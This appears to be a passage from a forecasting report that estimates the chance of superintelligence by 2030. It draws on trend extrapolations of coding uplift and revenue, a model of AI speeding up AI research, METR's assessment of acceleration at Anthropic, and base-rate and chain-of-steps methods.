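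Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of these criticisms and paid titotal $500. The main error was in calculating how much AI would speed up research between the present and the milestone, and fixing it moved the median about nine months later. They also made further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, the changes moved the median on Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

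They stood by the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than its 45% weight, though they admitted they had not explained it fully enough. When titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support, they replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model plus judgement is better than judgement alone.

titotal was right that the early dates came largely from an assumption and not from the data. That doesn't make the dates wrong, and progress since then has been closer to the fast end of what the model allowed. A plain exponential with a short doubling time would explain that progress too, so it does little to vindicate the particular curve.

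### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project has since come to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave it more weight than time horizons because it is easier to say what uplift an automated coder would provide. They extrapolated uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help.

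Their simple version has three parameters. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19:

t = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Using 32x, the median in the project's full model, would add less than four months.

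The present uplift is harder to estimate. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. A METR study had found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Such studies are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done.

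In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain (uplift minus one) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The last survey came just as Mythos Preview had put the company ahead of its usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but growing enthusiasm would make it look too short. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

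The table applies the formula to several values, with an invented 7-month doubling time as a slow case:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 1.04x | March 2029 | May 2030 | October 2031 |

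Few studies of programmers could reliably detect the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x uplift. But uplift minus one is five times as large at 1.2x, which makes the date about a year earlier at the 5-month rate. The method is most sensitive to such small differences when uplift is small. The two lower rows are also slightly pessimistic, since METR published its figures in February. Counting from that month gives November 2028 for 1.2x and November 2029 for 1.04x at the same rate.

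Three single numbers can't express how unsure the forecasters are. After running the full model and adjusting for what it leaves out, each gave a distribution for the automated coder:

| August 2026 forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

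By November the group was extrapolating trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Lifland and colleagues report that the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027. Neither calculation allows for AI speeding up the trend it extrapolates.

### Revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index

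Revenue is a rougher guide, but companies can less easily fool themselves about it. The AI Futures Project uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer and guesses what it will be when the automated coder arrives. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and by early 2026 its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If the automated coder arrives when revenue reaches ten times today's level (an invented threshold), the wait is 12 months at the old growth rate and 14 to 17 months at the slower ones.

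But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Revenue could stall while capabilities improve rapidly, particularly if a company keeps its best model for internal use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. In August the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. Nobody knows what score an automated coder would get, so the index alone can't predict when one will arrive. It is mainly useful for connecting other measures. For example, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and the project assumes in its model that each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied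 by gains in algorithmic efficiency) adds a fixed number of points.

Such conversions assume that a point always represents the same amount of progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better, so an apparent acceleration could be an artifact of the scale. The objection applies less to revenue and uplift, which have natural units, than to an index built from test scores.

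People can fit different trends to the same data even when they agree on the scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. Growth on that version rose from about 15 to 29 points a year, or 1.9 times, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the graph with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one then fitted quite well.

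In August, Kokotajlo reached much the same date for the automated coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue. Lifland and his co-authors found this agreement somewhat encouraging, though it is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs each time. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

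### Faster progress, weaker measurements

METR has tried to replace the tests that models had outgrown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement (summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

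Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer. The finding matters more for the later milestones than for the automated coder, because coding is unusually easy to check. A superhuman AI researcher must also decide which experiments are worth running, and it may take months to see whether it chose well. A forecaster who treats a coding trend as a trend in research ability will probably predict the superhuman AI researcher too early.

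Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the measure. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, show a break from the earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's capability index do not. To explain the difference, METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, a forecaster would shorten the doubling time if extrapolating from perplexity but leave it unchanged if using the ECI.

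### From the automated coder to superintelligence

A date for the automated coder sets only a rough earliest date for superintelligence. The central estimate in Kokotajlo's model is that superintelligence follows the coder by one year. If the gap is exactly one year, the coder must arrive by the end of 2029 for superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2030. Linear interpolation between the percentiles of his August distribution gives this a probability of about 85%. With the older setting for research taste, the gap is 1.75 years and the probability is about 73%.

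Lifland's August dates, combined with his December 2025 estimates of the gap, give only about 25%. His probability for the automated coder by the same deadline was just over 50%. Both calculations treat the gap as unrelated to the arrival date, which probably makes their results too low. They are also out of date, because by November every forecaster in the group's update gave at least a 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

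The same trend lines aren't a reliable guide to progress after the automated coder, because all the data come from years when humans did most of the research, and an AI that replaces the engineers would change the rate of progress. Estimates of the size of that change vary widely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) stretched their scenario to match the slower pace they had observed, which put full coding automation in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (November 2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds.

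## Modelling research done by AI

Most forecasts that give superintelligence a high chance by 2030 depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Trend lines can't show how strong this loop will become, so forecasters have to model it. The date depends mostly on whether each round of improvement is faster or slower than the last.

### A simple model of the loop

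AI companies improve their software by finding algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Let A be the efficiency of a company's best algorithms, L its research labour (people and AI together, adjusted for quality) and K the computing power it has for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs by multiplying powers of them, in what they call a Cobb–Douglas function. That gives

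growth rate of A = c × Lᵅ × K¹⁻ᵅ / Aᵝ

where c is a constant. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to computing power. The exponent β measures diminishing returns: the easy ideas run out as A rises, so the same effort produces slower growth. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A makes growth about 1.4 times slower for the same inputs.

For years companies hired more people and bought more chips, which roughly offset the diminishing returns and kept progress steady. Once AI does the research, labour no longer depends on hiring. Better algorithms let a company run more AI workers on the same chips, and each worker is more capable. Suppose that doubling A multiplies the AI labour by 2 to the power λ. With computing power fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to A to the power αλ − β, and progress accelerates if

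αλ > β

Forecasters call the accelerating case an intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity because it needs no extra chips. If αλ is smaller than β, progress slows, though at a company that keeps buying chips it would settle at a steady rate instead of stopping.

The table uses invented values. Labour has a weight α of 0.5 and λ is 1.6, so αλ is 0.8. The first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months.

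| Diminishing returns (β) | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% less time than the last | 28 months |
| 0.8 | The same time | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 23% more time than the last | 15 years |

All three companies start at the same speed, so an observer could not tell them apart from the first doubling alone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop in much the same way and examines recent evidence on each link. The evidence so far is mainly about λ, which measures how much extra research labour a better AI provides.

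### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence is METR's estimate, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

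The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

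METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company described "signs of life" there.

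Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders can examine the case for a doubling, but they have to trust METR on how much of it AI caused, which the feedback loop depends on. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that person's work.

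Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The agreement between the figures is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but both organisations relied on Anthropic's records.

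After the assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist posted a rival explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this speed-up. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later. This would also help explain the estimate of 1.4, since METR's earlier period already includes most of OpenAI's faster progress.

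I'd expect the two explanations to separate soon.

A one-off gain from reinforcement learning should make the trend line steeper but leave it straight, while a strengthening feedback loop should keep bending it upwards. A single jump at the first Mythos model fits the public models fairly well, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

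### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Research done by AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress supplied a share s of past growth, then doubling the growth rate of effective compute while training compute grows at its old rate requires algorithmic progress to be 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times for a share of one half and 2.5 times for a share of two thirds. Cotra starts from 2.5 to 3 and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

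Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, which means α = 0.5 in the model above. If only labour increases, research speeds up by the square root of the increase, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Suppose several months of fast progress have made ideas 25% harder to find than they would otherwise have been. The middle of Cotra's range then gives a labour requirement of (2.5 × 1.25)², or 9.8 times the old amount. Cotra's own estimate is about 10, with a wide margin of error.

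Tenfold labour here means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this speedup serial labour acceleration, and its author thought even a fourfold speedup from the first Mythos model was very unlikely.

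Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table below assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms accounted for half of past growth, and omits the last step.

| Overall pace, relative to the past | Algorithmic progress due to AI | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 2.4x | 6x |
| 2.9x | 4.0x | 16x |

The labour required also depends on α, the weight of labour. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires 4.6 times as much labour if α is 0.6 and 9.9 times as much if α is 0.4.

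Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models, surprisingly close to 10x. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff, so the error may well be smaller now.

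Counting lines of code gives a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function implies that eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the output. AI also tends to write longer code. If it uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the increase in output falls to about 2.1 times.

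The 2.8x and 10x figures differ partly because the code figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, the rate Kokotajlo used in August, then 2.8x in mid-May becomes 4.6x in mid-October, and 2.1x becomes 3.2x. Help with tasks other than coding would raise both numbers. An autumn uplift of 3x to 6x fits most of this evidence without implying that anyone was badly wrong, and it would correspond to an overall pace of about 1.5 to 1.9 times the old one.

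### Computing power and retraining

A large uplift today does not guarantee an explosion. AI workers can propose experiments much faster than a company's chips can run them, and a Cobb–Douglas function probably understates this problem, because it lets labour replace computing power without limit. Economists have a more general formula with an extra parameter, ρ, for how easily one input replaces the other. With equal weights and computing power fixed at 1, it is

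research speed = (0.5 × Lᵖ + 0.5)^(1/ρ), where p = ρ

When ρ is below zero, speed has a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Speed with 10x labour | Speed with 100x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| Less easily (ρ = −0.25) | 2.7x | 5.3x | 16x |
| With difficulty (ρ = −0.5) | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| With great difficulty (ρ = −1) | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

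At 10x labour, the second and third rows fall within Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for algorithmic progress, and the first is just above it. At 100x, the rows differ widely. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion without the formula, arguing that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists had endorsed, but that computing power could still become a limit a bit later. Davidson always found this weaker claim the most plausible.

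Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might be unable to discover or use them until the company has more chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against both worries, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Retraining is a separate constraint, since many improvements have no effect until a company trains a new model with them. Suppose each training run takes three months and delivers one doubling. In the accelerating row of the first table, doublings from the fifth one on would otherwise take less than three months each, so ten doublings would take 36 months instead of 28. A company could avoid part of this delay by combining several improvements in one run. Retraining would therefore lengthen an explosion by months, while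 a hard limit on what labour can do without more chips could prevent one.

Davidson thinks that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, and that an explosion afterwards has become more likely but "still could go either way". Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. A 1.9-fold acceleration adds 0.9 to the normal pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72 in total. In the August version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even on Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

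The forecasters then conditioned the model on the new figure. The model runs many simulations, each with its own values for uncertain quantities such as research taste, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in these simulations was February 2027. AI usually had good research taste already, and in the median case it matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

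They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, conditioned on 1.7x | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift to AI software research per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if there is a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
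| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the parameters. The method based on uplift to software research gives December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if all meaningful automation happened in the past year.

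February is probably too early. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later, because that history implies slower growth than in most of the simulations they had kept. The conditioning also relies on the part of the model that had just failed, since the remaining simulations come from a thin tail of the model's distribution. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, which METR would not find surprising, the forecasters kept the wrong simulations. Nearly all the methods in the table depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

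After weighing the results, every forecaster in the group thought SAR would more likely than not arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their probabilities of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. All these estimates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

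Mowshowitz was more cautious, and in a post of 18 November put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thought that many people were reacting late to facts the companies had already made public, and that some were now overreacting.

### Google DeepMind's experience

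Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

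A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI improves itself without people.

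Both statements can be true. In the simple model, a company has to keep adding research labour just to hold its pace steady, and AI could supply that labour without making the index rise faster. The October report deserves more weight for forecasting because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while the interview contains no numbers.

Google's result is good evidence that heavy use of AI for coding does not automatically double a company's pace. It lowers the probability that METR's finding holds across the industry, and it should make a forecaster somewhat less sure that the finding holds at Anthropic, although Anthropic's AI might be better at research than Google's, or its staff might use it more. The result matters less for the date of the first superintelligence, which depends on the fastest company, not the average one.

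### From automated research to superintelligence by 2030

The probability of TED-AI before 2028 gives a rough lower limit on the probability of superintelligence by 2030, because at least three years would remain. Lifland gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder. TED-AI is a later milestone, so the gap from it to superintelligence should be shorter. Multiplying 60% by the group's 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 gives 21% to 39%. If the chance of getting from TED-AI to superintelligence within three years is 90%, the result is 32% to 59%. Both ranges leave out cases where TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later and superintelligence still follows by 2030, so the forecasters' real probabilities must be higher.

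Superintelligence might also emerge without an intelligence explosion, from many copies of a human-level model working together. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what would happen if models stayed at human level while computing power kept growing. According to 新智元's Chinese article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a thousand copies multiplying tenfold each year would become 100 million in five years, and 100 million fast-thinking copies sharing what they know would amount to a superintelligence. This route is probably too slow to matter much by 2030, because a thousand copies at the start of 2028 would grow to only a million by the end of 2030.

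Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He was speaking for himself in an interview published on 16 November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He described systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which is close to this report's definition of ASI.

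His probability for 2030 must be higher than a third, but how much higher depends on how far a year without superintelligence should lower the chance for later years. If the chance stayed at one third every year, the probability over four years would be 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. But a 2027 without superintelligence would suggest that the loop was weaker than it had looked, so the chance in later years should fall. If it halved each year, the four-year total would be 51%. The second assumption seems more realistic, because a loop strong enough to produce superintelligence by 2030 would probably have visible effects well before then.

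## Estimating from base rates and chains of required steps

A forecaster can list everything that must happen for superintelligence to arrive by 2030 and multiply the probabilities, or check how often comparable technologies have arrived or spread that quickly. These simpler methods usually give much lower probabilities than models of automated research. People who doubt short timelines also point to obstacles outside software and to ordinary work that AI still does badly. Many of their estimates are for when AI will change the economy, which could be years after a company builds the first superintelligence.

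### Multiplying the required steps

If an event requires steps A₁ to Aₙ, its probability is

P(all steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | all earlier steps)

Small differences in the probability of each step compound quickly. Five steps at 70% each give a 17% chance that all of them happen, and five at 90% give 59%. With ten steps, the chances fall to 3% and 35%, and an even chance requires about 93% per step.

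*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to a question posed by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will be deployed at scale by 2043.

| Step, given the steps above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for such an AI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
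| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Far greater production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI, for example by its own warnings | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and predicted that few would get above 10%.

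The estimate is low largely because of the event chosen. A superintelligence in one company's data centre needn't be cheap, control robots or run on a much larger supply of chips. Without those three steps, the product is 9%. Also removing the steps for avoiding regulation and AI-caused delay, to get a no-slowdown forecast, raises it to 14%, or 36 times the original figure. This conversion is rough because the later probabilities were conditional on the removed steps having happened.

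Chains like this commonly go wrong in three ways. The first is treating the steps as independent when they aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very good at research. If it does, each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 50% chance. Each step then has a 70% chance overall, and a forecaster who treats the steps as independent calculates 0.7⁵, or 17%. The correct chance that all five happen is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is 31%.

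The second fault is using probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps. In the same example, the fifth step has an 87% chance once the first four have succeeded, because their success is evidence that AI is good at research. Multiplying such conditional probabilities gives the right answer even though the steps are related.

The third is leaving out alternative routes. If a step has a 70% chance of succeeding by one method and a 50% chance by an unrelated one, its overall probability is 85%. The chance that five such steps all succeed is 44%.

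Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied making the second and third mistakes. They had kept the steps generic to avoid excluding other routes. They had also assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and would face a higher risk of war and regulation.

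That defence is reasonable for the political steps but weaker for the technical ones. They doubted that AI would greatly speed up progress in hardware, so assuming the algorithms had been invented did little to raise their probability for the running-costs step, which at 16% was the lowest in the chain. The 16% also depends on their estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who also doubts short timelines, used 10¹⁵ in 2025. With his figure, matching a brain would take at least 100,000 times less computing power, which is roughly enough to close the gap they saw between computers and brains.

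Later events have not settled any of the ten steps, since all of them run to 2043. The first step is the closest to being settled. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest public model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with gaps in important areas. The second step is still open. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel maintains that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). No regulation, war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but those risks remain.

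Increasing the probability of the first step to 95% and the second to 80%, both invented updates, raises the original forecast only from 0.4% to 1.3%. The version that omits the steps for cheap AI, robots, mass production and avoiding deliberate slowdowns rises from 14% to 45%. Both forecasts are for 2043, not 2030, but they show how much the probabilities of the two events now differ.

### Base rates and comparison classes

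A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of similar cases. The difficulty is choosing the class.

One natural reference class is powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, personal computers and the internet. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates that after personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, it took about 20 years before most jobs used them. None of the three technologies transformed the world within four years of becoming useful.

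Zero out of three is weak evidence, though. After s successes in n cases, Laplace's standard rule estimates the chance of success in the next case as (s + 1) / (n + 2), which gives 20% for zero out of three and about 5% for zero out of twenty. The class also measures how fast people adopted existing inventions, so it is a poor guide to when someone will build a superintelligence.

Another class is skills at which machines overtook people. A computer first beat a chess grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and another beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In Go, computers went from first beating a professional to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months. Mathematics has moved about as fast. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics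 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

In this reference class, going from professional to superhuman performance within a few years looks normal, but the class includes only successes in fields where a computer can check the answer. Superintelligence would require the same jump in nearly every field, including many where nobody can check answers quickly.

A forecaster can also treat superintelligence as an invention that people have been attempting for some time without success. Laplace's rule then gives, after n years of failure, a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that it arrives in the next m years. For the four years to the end of 2030:

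| Start counting from | Years without success | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950, Alan Turing's paper on thinking machines | 76 | 5% |
| 2012, the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition | 14 | 21% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 44% |

People can defend any of these dates, and the choice changes the answer ninefold. The formula also uses no measurements of AI, so it is more useful as a starting point than as a forecast. Someone who starts at 5% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 19 to reach an even chance, while someone who starts at 21% needs a factor of about 4. METR's findings at Anthropic could plausibly justify a factor of 4. Justifying a factor of 19 would take much more confidence that AI caused the acceleration and that the acceleration will continue.

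### Erdil's case for slower automation

In 2025 Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. In one argument, he considered when Nvidia's annual revenue would reach $20 trillion, roughly what he estimated remote workers worldwide earn in a year. Extending Nvidia's recent exponential growth gave seven or eight years, but he expected that growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, by about 30% with each doubling.

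Newer data can update this calculation. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). That annualizes to $463 billion, which must double 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, revenue would reach that level in 2032. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, it would take about 17 years, until 2043. Growth has not yet slowed as Erdil expected, but one year of fast growth is weak evidence about the next five doublings.

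Erdil's second argument was that to automate all remote work, AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains now doing that work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of multi-step research that AI agents do. Erdil expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved on to tasks that evolution had shaped human brains to do well.

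This is a good reason to expect slow automation of the whole economy. It is a weaker argument against a single superintelligence, which needs only as much computing power as one company can supply.

The third argument does apply to superintelligence. Erdil thought the feedback loop in AI research would probably run short of real-world data and computing power for experiments. He called his arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months within the next decade without a large increase in computing power.

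Erdil, one of the best-known defenders of long timelines, had moved towards earlier dates by November 2026, when he was working at Google DeepMind. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. If the yearly chance of such a singularity stays constant, the probability of superintelligence by that route alone is roughly 13–26% by the end of 2030.

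Kokotajlo put the chance of a software-only singularity over the same three years above 50%. He replied that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and limitations such as needing far more data than people do would disappear fairly quickly. According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that a serious plan was needed either way.

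In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to Kokotajlo's assumption, in his reply, that AI research can solve the data problem. METR measured how far AI has automated AI research at Anthropic, but that measurement doesn't show how hard it is to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). If experts in other fields learn mainly from experience that nobody has recorded, even brilliant AI researchers might have to wait for the data.

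The estimate depends heavily on the step from SAR to TED-AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SAR has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and that TED-AI, once it exists, has a 90% chance of leading to superintelligence by the end of 2030. If the step from SAR to TED-AI has a 90% chance of happening in time, the chance of completing all three steps is 57%. If it has a 30% chance, the result is 19%. A forecaster who accepts all of METR's findings could hold either view of that step.

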